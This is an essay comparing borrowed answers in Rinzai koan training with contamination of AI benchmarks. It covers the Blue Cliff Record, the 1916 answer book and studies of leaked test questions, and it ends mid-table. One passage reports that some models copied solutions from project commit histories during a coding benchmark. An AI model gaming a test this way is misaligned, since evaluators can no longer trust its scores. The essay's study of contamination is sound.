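# Detecting Memorized Answers in Koan Practice and AI Evaluation

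## What koans and AI benchmarks are meant to test

A koan is a short story, question or phrase that a student of Zen Buddhism must respond to in front of a teacher. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Both tests become harder to interpret once their answers circulate. Students in Rinzai, the Japanese school of Zen with a long koan curriculum, have for centuries learned accepted responses by hearsay or from secret notebooks, and since 1916 from a printed book. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text that developers gather largely from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. A Zen teacher or an AI evaluator who receives a correct answer may therefore wonder whether it came from what they were testing for or from a copy.

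A koan teacher wants to know whether a student has changed, so the response has to be the student's own. An AI evaluator wants to know what a model can do, and doesn't mind if the model acquired an ability by processing billions of pages of other people's writing, as long as the ability holds up on new questions. The comparison is an analogy between two practices that developed separately, and because their aims differ, a method that detects borrowed answers in one may fail in the other.

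### The koan and the private interview

Many koans record exchanges between Chinese masters and their students. According to Mohr's *Emerging from Nonduality*, a history of koan practice in the Rinzai school, commentators explained the Chinese word behind "koan" as the case documents of a magistrate. Heine's *Zen Koans* describes the typical story as a kind of contest in which an enlightened master gets the better of a disciple with a clever saying or a probing question.

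Beginners in Rinzai monasteries usually start with one of two koans. In the older one, a monk asks the Chinese master Zhaozhou (Joshu in Japanese) whether a dog has buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. Zhaozhou answers "Mu", meaning "no" or "has not", although Zen doctrine holds that all living beings have buddha-nature. The student has to show the teacher what this "Mu" is. The other koan comes from Hakuin Ekaku (1686–1769), the Japanese teacher whom the tradition credits with reviving the Rinzai school. Two hands clap and make a sound; what is the sound of one hand?

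In *Capping-Phrase Practice in Japanese Rinzai Zen*, Hori, who was a monk at the Daitoku-ji monastery, describes a koan as an artificial problem that a teacher sets to bring on a real religious crisis. He rejects the popular labels "riddle" and "paradox". The student concentrates on the koan and tries to solve it, but every attempt fails. The student begins to doubt the koan or the teacher, and then their own self. In the full form of the practice, this doubt grows until ordinary thinking stops. Hakuin described the state as being frozen in an ice sheet that stretched for thousands of miles, with only the "Mu" remaining, until the sound of a temple bell broke the ice.

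The frozen state is only deep concentration. Awakening (*kensho*) comes when that state shatters and the person returns to the ordinary world of separate things with first-hand insight into their emptiness. Hori's reading of the one-hand koan explains why a student cannot receive the answer from somebody else. As long as the student treats the koan as an object to work on, the mind and the problem are separate, and these are the two hands. The student grasps the point by ceasing to stand apart from the question, and so becomes an example of what the question is about. Hori uses both senses of "realize" here, because the student understands something by making it real.

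The test is a private, one-to-one interview (*sanzen*). The student presents a response, and the teacher (*roshi*), a Zen master with the authority to give koans and judge responses, accepts or rejects it. Monasteries normally hold these interviews at least once a day, and some hold as many as seven a day during weeks of intensive meditation. Mohr compares the koan to a screen onto which students project their understanding for the teacher to see. Teachers commonly advise against explanations and general remarks; a response should be sharp and leave a definite impression. The koans themselves are in print, but the Buddhist magazine Tricycle explains that the responses should stay between teacher and student. A first koan can take from half a year to several years.

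Hori states flatly that no monk can pass the first koan without demonstrating awakening. This is slightly at odds with his remark that the required first responses have become fixed and that monks sometimes learn them by hearsay. On his account, the checking questions that teachers ask after the main answer prevent monks from passing with a learned response alone.

Even an honest pass is only a sign of what the teacher is looking for. Hori reports that many beginners treat passing the koan as the goal and meditation as the means, and that teachers warn them they have it backwards. Mohr quotes a 1994 sermon in which the Rinzai teacher Morinaga Soko said he was eagerly waiting for a student possessed by irrepressible joy, and "not looking for an answer to the koan". Mohr compares this with the diary of the philosopher Nishida Kitaro, who noted on August 3, 1903, that his teacher had accepted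 his understanding of "Mu" and that he was not especially delighted. The entry suggests that a student can give an accepted answer without experiencing the upheaval it should indicate, even when nobody has cheated. It does not prove the teacher wrong, since the force of a first insight varies a good deal from person to person.

Some monks also have practical reasons to want to pass koans without the upheaval of the Great Doubt. Most Rinzai monasteries have many monks who stay only two or three years, long enough to qualify as temple priests. Hori concedes that for many of them, koan practice may amount to little more than solving riddles and learning a ritual language. He says his account of the Great Doubt and what follows describes what the practice ought to be.

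Hori means "the student's own" in an everyday sense. Someone who has been to Indonesia knows that it is hot there in a way that someone who has only heard about it does not. Hori recalls a Zen master listing five things that no one can do for another person: eating, sleeping, urinating, defecating and attaining awakening. None of this requires a mystical state free of all concepts, an idea Hori thinks is confused. Scholars dispute whether accepted koan responses show any special experience, but the rule in the interview is that a borrowed response fails even if it is word for word the right one.

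### What a benchmark score estimates

A large language model is a program that generates continuations of a text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "Once upon a time", which a model might continue with "there was a fierce dragon". The program is a network with an enormous number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of existing text, and the training procedure then adjusts the settings slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over a vast body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text, and further training turns it into one that answers questions. The basic procedure treats an exam question like any other sentence, so if the training text contains a question followed by its answer,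 training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarks to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defense research agency, needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. The paper identifies four parts of such a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split in two, a measure of error and a public ranking. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grayscale image. Current methods get about 99.87 percent right, and researchers consider the problem solved.

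The two portions of the dataset matter most. Developers may do as they like with the training set, and they must keep the test set out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning turns. The reason for it is statistical. Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions. Write *x*ᵢ for a question, *y*ᵢ for its correct answer and *f*(*x*ᵢ) for the answer of model *f*, and let ℓ be 0 when the two answers agree and 1 when they differ. The model's error on the benchmark is then the share of questions it gets wrong:

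$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Nobody cares much about those *n* questions for their own sake. What people want to know is the expected error, the average over all the questions that could have come from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big]$$

A model's test score is useful as an estimate of its true success rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound. The test questions must be independent of the model, so that no one has used them in training. They must also be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to meet. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent, its score on a test of 1,000 questions will typically be within a percentage point or two of that.

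Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, and it breaks the first condition. The score still accurately records how the model did on those questions, but it is no longer useful for predicting how the model will do on others. Adding questions doesn't help if they have leaked too. Contamination is common. OpenAI acknowledged that portions of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in the training data of its 2023 model GPT-4, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. Altered copies of test questions can also raise scores, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model research by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026).

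Even a clean score supports only the claim that the model will do about as well on more questions of the same kind. People usually want to claim more, for instance that a model can reason about law or morality. That broader claim depends on construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles on language model benchmarks, warns that without construct validity a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

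An evaluator learns something useful even if a benchmark only predicts how well a model will answer similar questions. Predicting success on further koans isn't enough for a Zen teacher, because a student's response matters only as evidence of what has happened to the student.

### Memorization and understanding

For testing purposes, memorization means reproducing a stored response, and understanding means also handling questions for which the test-taker has no stored answer. These definitions cover only what a tester can observe. They leave open what understanding is like as an experience, and whether a language model has experiences at all. The extreme case of memorization is a lookup table. A table with the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions scores 100 percent on them, but on new questions with four options each, its score falls to chance, about 25 percent.

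Real test-takers fall somewhere between the table and its opposite. Gan and colleagues describe research that traced model abilities back to the training text and found that the mix depends on the task. Models relied most on memorization for factual questions, and larger models did so more. They produced more new output in translation and reasoning. Even "stored" is a loose word, because models can piece a memory together from passages that only partly overlap. One proposed measure counts a passage as memorized if a much shorter prompt gets the model to produce it. This gives a number, but someone still has to decide how much shorter the prompt must be.

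A model that has memorized some answers may still be able to reason. Discover's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* describes tests of language models that had partly memorized a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the models, including ones from the most affected families, still showed strong signs of mathematical reasoning that carried over to other problems. Memorization may even come before generalization. InfoQ's *Looks Good to Me* (2026) describes an effect called grokking, in which a network that has already memorized its training examples continues training and eventually compresses them into a simple pattern that works on data it has not seen.

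Recall is a legitimate part of most skills, but it becomes a problem when it replaces the ability or insight being tested. A good doctor remembers the symptoms of measles instead of working them out for each patient. Koan students also memorize and look things up. After passing a koan, a monk in the main Rinzai lineages searches special phrase books for a capping phrase, a line of verse that expresses the koan's point. Hori sees no conflict in this, since the monk uses an insight he already has to choose the verse.

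People, like machines, seem able to give correct answers without understanding them. Some researchers use the term "potemkin understanding" for a model that defines a concept correctly but cannot recognize or supply an example of it, and they hold that no human would give that combination of answers. The forum post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students often memorize definitions and standard problems and pass exams without much understanding. The objection seems right, and the monks who learn their responses by hearsay are an example.

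The operational definition has its own weakness, as the case of a horse named Clever Hans showed in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers to sums he had never met by watching for his questioners' small, unconscious movements. He had not memorized the answers and could not do arithmetic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), treats the horse as a cautionary tale and argues that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition are still lacking. Success on new questions counts as understanding only after the tester has ruled out other ways of getting the answer. In a private interview, where student and teacher sit face to face day after day, one such way is to read the teacher's expression.

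### Earlier comparisons

Contamination is usually compared to an ordinary exam. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asks how anyone can evaluate models that have studied the answers before the test. Turing (1950), the paper in which Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation, made a related comparison much earlier. It does not mention Zen, but it points out that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether somebody understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined asking a machine why its own sonnet used a summer's day and whether a spring day would do as well. A machine that only played back a recording of the poem could not keep answering such questions.

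Other writers have discussed koans and language models together, but for different purposes. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025) interprets a scripture-like text written by an AI system and treats one of its lines, "What writes the writer who writes these lines?", as a koan. The blog post *Zen + ChatGPT* (2023) is closer to the problem of borrowed answers. It reproduces a story written by ChatGPT in which a young man gets the answer to his koan from ChatGPT, repeats it to a monk and passes. The blogger replies in the comments that a real Zen master would notice. Neither piece compares koan testing with benchmark contamination, and the model in the blog's story supplies the leaked answer instead of being tested, as it would be in AI evaluation.

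## How koan answers came to circulate

In the early twelfth century, the Chinese master Yuanwu Keqin (1063–1135) lectured on one hundred koans. His students' notes became the *Blue Cliff Record*, the most admired koan collection in Chan, the Chinese tradition from which Zen comes. According to a story told by later editors, Yuanwu's leading disciple, Dahui Zonggao (1089–1163), burned the book after his own students memorized it and recited it to him.

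### The Blue Cliff Record

An earlier master, Xuedou Chongxian (980–1052), had chosen the book's koans and written a poem on each. Yuanwu added introductions, long prose comments and short remarks between the lines. In the first koan, an emperor asks the Indian monk Bodhidharma who he is, and Bodhidharma says he doesn't know. Yuanwu remarks that this reply, Bodhidharma's second in the conversation, isn't worth half a penny. He never labels anything as the accepted response to a koan, but a student could borrow a remark like this one to answer a teacher, and it would sound like Zen.

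The *Blue Cliff Record* circulated well before anyone prepared an official edition. Guan Wudang, who had heard Yuanwu's lectures, explained in a postface of 1125 that Yuanwu had given them at three temples and that disciples had begun writing them down twenty years earlier (reprinted with the text in Ouyang 歐陽, *《碧嚴集》點校*). Yuanwu never asked to see the notes. Copies had spread in all directions and picked up errors, and people who couldn't follow the argument had rewritten passages. Heine (2016), in *Chan Rhetoric of Uncertainty in the Blue Cliff Record*, dates the first publication to 1128.

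Fojian Huiqin (1059–1117), who had trained under the same teacher as Yuanwu, had already objected to the lectures themselves. He wrote to Yuanwu that he was afraid younger students would hear such sharp, novel phrases and think that Buddhism consisted of them. Hirota (廣田, 2004) quotes the letter in *大慧宗呆の『碧巌録』焼却の問題*, a Japanese study of the burning. Dahui later recalled that Yuanwu stopped lecturing on the koans after this rebuke, but by then the notes were already circulating.

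### What Dahui destroyed

Xiling, the abbot of Jingshan monastery, gave the fullest account of the burning in a postface of 1317. Students were coming to Dahui's room with rather unusual replies, and he grew suspicious. As soon as he probed, their replies lost their sharpness. When he questioned them again, they confessed: "I memorized it from the *Blue Cliff Collection*. I haven't really awakened." Dahui feared that later students would neglect the root of the matter and collect phrases to sound quick, so he burned the book. Xiling's words for interrogation and confession come from the courtroom, as does the word "koan."

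Xiling wrote that Dahui exposed memorized answers with two rounds of questions, but he was writing about 150 years after Dahui's death. Others who wrote prefaces and postfaces for the same edition agreed that Dahui had destroyed the book, but gave different reasons. Fang Hui, in 1300, thought that the highest truth does not need words at all. Jingri, in 1302, wrote that students had been drowning in intellectual understanding. Apart from Xiling, only the writer of an unsigned notice for the reprint said that Dahui caught students out in his private room.

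A letter from Dahui's lifetime is better evidence. The monk Xinwen Tanben told the official Zhang Jiucheng, who died in 1159, that young students had been reciting Yuanwu's book in the morning and studying it in the evening, and calling this the highest learning. Xinwen wrote that Dahui smashed the printing blocks when he came to Fujian and saw how far the habit had gone. The letter supports the claim that students memorized the book, but Xinwen doesn't mention a fire or a confession in it.

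Hirota doubts that there were any printing blocks for Dahui to destroy. Dahui never mentions the *Blue Cliff Record* in his recorded sayings, and he refers to Yuanwu's lectures so vaguely that Hirota suspects they were not yet in print. D. T. Suzuki, the Japanese scholar who edited one of the early manuscripts, had raised a similar doubt, arguing that the compilers of the chronicle of Dahui's life would surely have mentioned it if he had destroyed his master's printing blocks. Hirota concludes that Dahui probably destroyed handwritten copies of the lectures, in or around 1134. This is hard to reconcile with the publication date of 1128 that Heine accepts. Heine too says that few facts about the affair are clear, and he dates the loss of the book to around 1140. Hori, the former Daitoku-ji monk, calls the story a legend.

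Some kind of destruction is still plausible. Hirota reports that one of Dahui's disciples burned a collection of Dahui's sayings because students had become attached to it, and later published a new one. In a sermon at the end of 1134, Dahui described monks who have to preach the next day and lie awake all night, memorizing two lines from one booklet and two from another. They patch these together into something as pretty as brocade, he said, but anyone with a clear eye finds the result laughable. The passage shows that Dahui knew people were passing off written phrases as their own insight, but it doesn't confirm Xiling's scene in the interview room, because these monks are preaching.

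Copies of the book survived, whatever Dahui destroyed. In 1224 the northern Chinese master Wansong Xingxiu published a koan collection in which, by Heine's count, he cited Yuanwu's comments on at least a dozen koans. Around 1300 a layman named Zhang Mingyuan obtained part of a manuscript and two earlier editions, compared them and reprinted the book. His two sons became mentally ill, and some people took this as punishment for rescuing what Dahui had burned. Destroying the text could not have helped much with the existing students, since they had already memorized it.

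### Was it an answer book?

Heine thinks the contradictions in the *Blue Cliff Record* have a religious purpose, and that people who see the book as a literary distraction from awakening have misread it. Xuedou both praises and mocks the masters in the koans. Yuanwu admires Xuedou's poems, then accuses him of piling mud on dirt. Neither man settles what a koan means, so readers have to work it out for themselves. Yuanwu was also impatient with people who wanted solutions, such as those who said the sun-faced and moon-faced Buddhas in a master's phrase meant the left and right eyes. In another koan a teacher hits a disciple seven times, and Yuanwu complained that students wasted their time wondering why it wasn't six or eight.

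Other passages in the book support Heine. In the second koan, a monk presses Zhaozhou, the master of the "Mu" koan, on an apparent contradiction, and Zhaozhou says he doesn't know either. Yuanwu comments that Zen students of his day say they don't know as soon as anyone asks them a question. He says they are on the same road as Zhaozhou but not in the same track. So students were already copying answers from famous dialogues, and Yuanwu criticized them for it in the lectures that Dahui supposedly had to suppress.

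His commentary on the seventh koan includes a story about a monastery official who never came for interviews with his teacher, Fayan. The official explained that he had already found peace under another master. He had asked that master what a student's self is, and the master had answered, "The fire boy comes looking for fire." Fayan asked him what this meant. The official said it meant fire seeking fire. Fayan rejected this, and the man left. On the road he thought that a teacher with five hundred students must have something to offer, so he went back and asked Fayan his old question. Fayan answered, "The fire boy comes looking for fire," and the official awakened on the spot.

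The words were the same both times. The first time, the official had learned them from another teacher and could explain them sensibly, but this wasn't enough. The story should show readers that memorizing the book is pointless, but a student who wants to get through an interview may not care, and he can use the book's many striking phrases however firmly its author disapproves. Heine successfully defends Yuanwu against the charge of having written an answer key, but students may still have used the book as one.

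Dahui drew a similar distinction. Hirota quotes him as saying that the comments of his old teacher, Yuanwu, were fine for someone who had already finished the work, but that beginners would interpret them by their wording, which Yuanwu had failed to understand. Dahui instead had students concentrate on a single phrase from a koan, above all "Mu". By his own report, thirteen people awakened under his guidance in a little over two weeks in the spring of 1134. A single syllable gives a student almost nothing to quote, but later teachers still settled on accepted responses to "Mu", and those responses eventually leaked too.

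### The answer notebooks

Zen teachers in Japan took up the *Blue Cliff Record* soon after Zhang's reprint. By the fifteenth century some were arranging koans in a sequence of three parts, named for their position before, within and after the book. Another kind of writing, much closer to an answer key, developed around the same teaching.

Rinzai monks called these notebooks *missanroku* or *missancho*, from *missan*, "secret study". Peter Haskel, quoted in Terebess Online's *現代相似禅評論*, a reference page on the 1916 answer book, explains that a student might keep one to record the interviews in which his teacher gave him secret instruction on a koan or a series of koans. The notebooks were therefore first written by students who had been through the training themselves. If such a student later became a teacher, he would have a record of which responses his own teacher had accepted and what the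 teacher had asked next.

Soto, the other large Japanese school, had similar notebooks. Its monks called them *monsan*, apparently short for a phrase meaning "the secret instructions of this lineage". William Bodiford, a historian of Soto, discusses the notebooks in a study of the school's medieval period, when its lineages had their own secret koan instructions. Tricycle's writer, who trained mostly in Soto, notes though that the school doesn't generally use koans the way Rinzai does.

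Heine places esoteric teaching of the *missan* type in the sixteenth century, well before Hakuin was born. In the foreword to the English translation of the 1916 book, the Zen master Hirano Sojo writes that masters had passed the koans and their answers on in secret since Hakuin set up the Japanese system in the eighteenth century. His statement is better read as describing the curriculum in that book than as dating the whole system.

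Evaluators need a benchmark's answer key only for scoring, but a Zen notebook also recorded how a teacher taught. A lineage that destroyed its notebooks to stop cheating would have lost some of its own training. Teachers therefore had good reason to keep written records, even though students might copy them. It is hard to know how often this happened before the twentieth century, because neither the owner of a secret notebook nor the person copying it had much reason to disclose it. In the clearest case of a leak, the answers were sold in bookshops.

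### The book of 1916

In 1916 a Tokyo publisher brought out *Gendai sojizen hyoron* ("A Critique of Present-day Pseudo-Zen") under the pseudonym Hau Hoo. Bodiford, who identifies the author as Tominaga Shuho, points out that the pseudonym is a traditional term for Buddhism, roughly "King of the Teachings that Refute Substantiality", so Tominaga was presenting himself as a defender of the religion. Tricycle's translation, "The Arch-Destroyer of the Existent Order", makes him sound like an anarchist.

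Most of the book attacked the Rinzai masters of the day and how they conducted koan training. Tominaga thought they were frauds who had forgotten what Buddhism was about, and he printed the answers to prove it. He said that even a fool who had his book could be a Zen master. According to Bodiford, the answer section was an actual *missanroku*, and its publication revealed for the first time what these notebooks contained and how they were organized.

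Three kinds of material leaked: the main answers, the checking questions with the replies a teacher would accept, and the capping phrases. The main answers are often physical actions, which the notebook sets out like stage directions. In one koan, the student must show the original face they had before their parents brought them into the world. The answer is to place both hands on the chest and stand up. The entry on the sound of one hand has all three kinds, with more than a dozen checking questions, some of which have a choice of replies.

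*The Sound of the One Hand*, Yoel Hoffmann's 1975 translation of the 1916 book's answer section, lists 281 koans in its contents. It opens with the two beginners' koans, one hand and "Mu", and gives separate versions for the Inzan and Takuju schools, the two main Rinzai lineages. A group of miscellaneous koans follows, and then a series of 144 more. Hoffmann translated the final part of the 1916 book in a second volume in 1977. That part covers another hundred koans, from the Chinese master Xutang, with the responses of Hakuin's school.

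Tominaga's readers could therefore prepare for the checking questions as well. If a teacher kept to the notebook, a student who had memorized the book could in principle get from the first response to the final verse without any insight. The book could not supply the right timing or a convincing manner, and it was no help if the teacher departed from the notebook.

Hirano recalls in his foreword that the book caused a great sensation and seems to have embarrassed many masters. It sold well enough for a second printing in 1917. Tricycle reports that monks began presenting its answers in interviews, and that at least one teacher changed the traditional koans to confuse them. Terebess Online lists reprints in 1935 and 1971 and names the publisher of the second, so Tricycle's writer is probably mistaken in believing that nobody reissued the book later. Later in the century, some Kyoto shopkeepers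 kept photocopies of the answer section behind the counter for customers who asked, most of them reportedly novice monks. Hirano had also heard that photocopies were alarming the masters of his own day.

Hoffmann, an Israeli scholar who had studied Zen in Japan, wanted to introduce Western readers to what he considered the clearest and most correct picture of Zen. He added explanatory notes to his translation. For the original face, he explains that the student stands up with hands on chest to say "it's me" and so avoids a question that has no answer. A reader therefore learns both the gesture and an interpretation, and can repeat the interpretation if the teacher asks for one. German and Chinese versions followed in 1978 and 1983, and the New York Review of Books reissued the English version in 2016.

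Reading the answers seems to have been little use to people who wanted insight. Jaime Heiku McLeod, an American koan teacher, told Tricycle that as a student he sneaked a look at the translation because the whole process felt incomprehensible and he wanted somewhere to start. It felt like a dirty thing to do, and the answers seemed silly. He says that now, after the training, he can see what each one points to. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the book was a poor way to learn what the koans were supposed to teach. He doesn't say that he tried any of the answers on a teacher, so his account doesn't show whether they helped students pass, though the novices at the photocopy counter evidently thought they might.

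### Recitation or set forms

Tominaga accused the masters as well as the students. If one notebook could get a person through the curriculum, he thought, then the masters were only checking recitations, and some might have become masters by reciting. The worry was centuries old. In a 1304 preface to Zhang's reprint, a writer who called himself the Old Man of the Three Teachings complained of people with a bellyful of tangled words who could ask a thousand clever questions that had nothing to do with life and death. He compared them to the man in the Chinese proverb who drops his sword from a moving boat and notches the side to mark where it fell.

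Hori replies that fixed responses work like the set forms of the martial arts. Every karate student learns the same sequence of movements, and nobody calls this cheating or takes it as proof that the art is empty. The beginner and the expert make the same movements, but a good teacher can see the difference. In the same way, two monks might both thrust out a hand in the interview, one expressing an insight and the other copying a gesture.

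The comparison with karate answers part of the charge. A fixed response can still be meaningful, so the existence of a notebook doesn't prove that the masters did anything wrong. But karate teachers demonstrate their forms openly and expect beginners to imitate them, whereas Rinzai teachers expect students to find the response alone and have tried to keep the responses secret. If imitation were a harmless first stage, teachers would have little reason to hide the responses. Karate students also eventually have to spar against an opponent who isn't following the form. The closest equivalent in the interview is the checking questions, and Tominaga had published those along with their answers.

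Hirano took a more relaxed view, which is perhaps why he wrote forewords for both of Hoffmann's volumes. In the second he pointed out that Xutang's own comments on his hundred koans had never been secret, and that novices had known them from the start. He considered those comments about as close to perfect answers as anyone could get, and called the secret answers that Hakuin's school added later "at best, superfluous".

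## How benchmark answers reach a model and what they add to its score

Novices had to ask for the 1916 answer book at the counter, but a language model usually picks up benchmark answers without anyone intending it to. Its developer collects trillions of words, far more than anyone could read, and some of that text contains exam questions with their solutions.

### Routes into a model

The simplest route is a benchmark's own web page, which developers copy along with the rest of the web. In some cases the answers were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified, the industry's standard coding test for about eighteen months, has 500 problems in which a model must repair real faults in open-source Python projects. Programmers had already fixed all of these faults in public. The projects' release notes describe many of the changes, and people discuss both the code and the benchmark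 online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developers can hardly avoid such material. It recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, which are distinctive text that lets developers find and delete the files. Neither measure helps much once somebody has restated a question on a forum without the marker.

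Developers also search their training data for long runs of words that match a benchmark. Rewording or translating questions breaks up these runs, so the search can miss them. Contamination by reworded or translated questions is called evasive contamination, even when nobody meant to avoid detection.

A German research consortium disclosed an accidental case in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Soofi S, an open model. To give the model practice with exam formats, the team meant to include reworded English and German versions of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. One of these, a set of science questions called GPQA, has only test questions, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The team's software selected questions by that label, so the test questions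 were included. Three more benchmarks got in through similar mislabeling, although the team had not reported scores on those.

Outsiders noticed the GPQA questions soon after the release because the consortium had published its training data. They could not have done this with a model whose data is secret. The team withdrew its GPQA results and now addresses the cause by checking every source against an approved list. It also screens for matching runs of words, but rewording and translation tend to defeat this check.

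The reworded questions in Soofi S were machine-made, and such synthetic data is common. Droste and colleagues mention that the makers of two other models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, also generated training material from benchmarks. This is accepted practice as long as the material comes from a benchmark's training portion. The risk of contamination is harder to control if the model that writes the synthetic text has memorized test questions, since it may reproduce them with no label to check.

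Benchmark answers can also reach a model through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples after the main one. A few thousand test questions are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in the main training data, but they can make up most of a fine-tuning set, so a developer who wanted to cheat would probably put them there.

Some models find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes. This is like taking the notebook into the interview room. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this copying, but an evaluator can prevent it by removing access to the logs, which is much easier than removing an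 answer from a trained model.

### Exposure, recall and inflation

Discussions of leaks often conflate three claims: that a question was in the training data, that the model can reproduce the question or its answer, and that the model's score is higher as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model may retain nothing useful from a question that appeared once among trillions of words. It may be able to reproduce the solution to a problem it would have solved anyway, in which case the leak adds nothing to its score. A translated copy of a question may also raise the model's score even if the model cannot reproduce the original.

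Soofi S was certainly trained on leaked questions, but how much they inflated its score is unknown. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, without a sudden jump, during the training phase that included the leaked questions. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on a coding benchmark and 9 points on a science and mathematics exam. Droste and colleagues interpret the GPQA curve as slow inflation that looks just like real improvement. This is plausible, but the curve would look the same if the leak had added very little.

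Comparing Soofi S with another model doesn't show how much the leaked GPQA questions affected its score. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. But the two models' training data also differed in many other ways. To measure the leak's effect, the team would have had to train a second Soofi S on the same data without the GPQA questions, which would have been very expensive.

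AI researchers can train the same model with and without the benchmark answers and compare the results, at least when the model is cheap enough to train more than once. A Zen teacher can never find out how the same monk would have responded if he hadn't read the notebook.

### Models trained with and without the answers

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the network's adjustable settings). Within each size, they varied the number of copies of the MATH test in the training text, from none to as many as 3,162. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

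Scores stayed close to zero with up to ten copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies make up roughly 2 percent of its training data, so a few stray copies on the web would not have this effect. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Scores fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning mathematics they could use elsewhere.

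A more sensitive measure, cross-entropy loss, picks up exposure much earlier. It is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token of the correct solution. For each number of copies *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve relating the loss *L* on the test to *C*, the amount of computation used in training:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

The second term shrinks as computation increases, leaving *E*(*R*), the loss that no amount of further training on the same kind of data would remove. The estimate of *E*(*R*) was 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 copies. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 3 percent and 97 percent for the correct next token.

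Almost all the models trained on at least one copy of the test were below the estimated floor for clean data. If the curve holds, one copy of the test helps more than an unlimited amount of computation on clean text. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five small model sizes, and the researchers acknowledge a possible conflict with earlier work that called word-for-word memorization after a single exposure an illusion. The measurements themselves are easier to accept. One copy made the correct solutions more probable but didn't noticeably increase the number of correct answers. A sufficiently sensitive detector could therefore find real exposure in a model whose score needs no correction.

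Later training can weaken the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues normally trained their models on 20 tokens of text per parameter, then tried up to 16 times as much, using only fresh text for the extra training. This improved the clean models' loss on MATH but worsened that of heavily contaminated models, because the test now made up a smaller share of what they had seen. The extra text began to worsen loss at 32 copies of the test in the smallest models, and at a single copy in models with 93 million parameters. Developers now commonly use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Soofi S was trained on several hundred, although its leaked questions arrived in a late phase, with less fresh text after them.

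Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had earlier seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. The contaminated models seem to have learned something general while forgetting the solutions, since the loss on problems with changed numbers fell in 14 of 17 conditions. If a model does worse on a test after fine-tuning, it may be forgetting memorized answers.

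The length of the answer also matters because a model reciting it can go wrong at any token. If the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution about 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution about 2 percent. Heavily contaminated models can avoid this decline because their chance of getting each token right can rise as the solution goes on. When these models always chose the most probable token, length made little difference.

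But the models recited solutions less reliably when Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, from 0 to 1. The largest model, trained on 316 copies, lost about 45 percent of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of about 400. A leaked multiple-choice answer is just a letter or a few words, so it should be much easier to retain than a page of working.

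These models were tiny by current standards and initially could not do any mathematics. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used two existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and invented questions that no amount of skill could answer. Each of the 2,048 tasks is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model sees four candidate values and an arbitrary code for the task. Only a private registry records which value belongs to which code, so a model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess and will be right 25 percent of the time.

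For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, small add-ons that change how a model behaves. One adapter learned the registry entries for half of the tasks and the other adapter learned the rest. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. With *N* tasks, the effect of exposure is the average difference in accuracy between them:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\left(\bar{Y}_{f}^{\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_{f}^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

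Each task is compared with itself, so the difference can't come from one half being easier. It can't come from extra training in general either, since both adapters had the same amount.

| Model and type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
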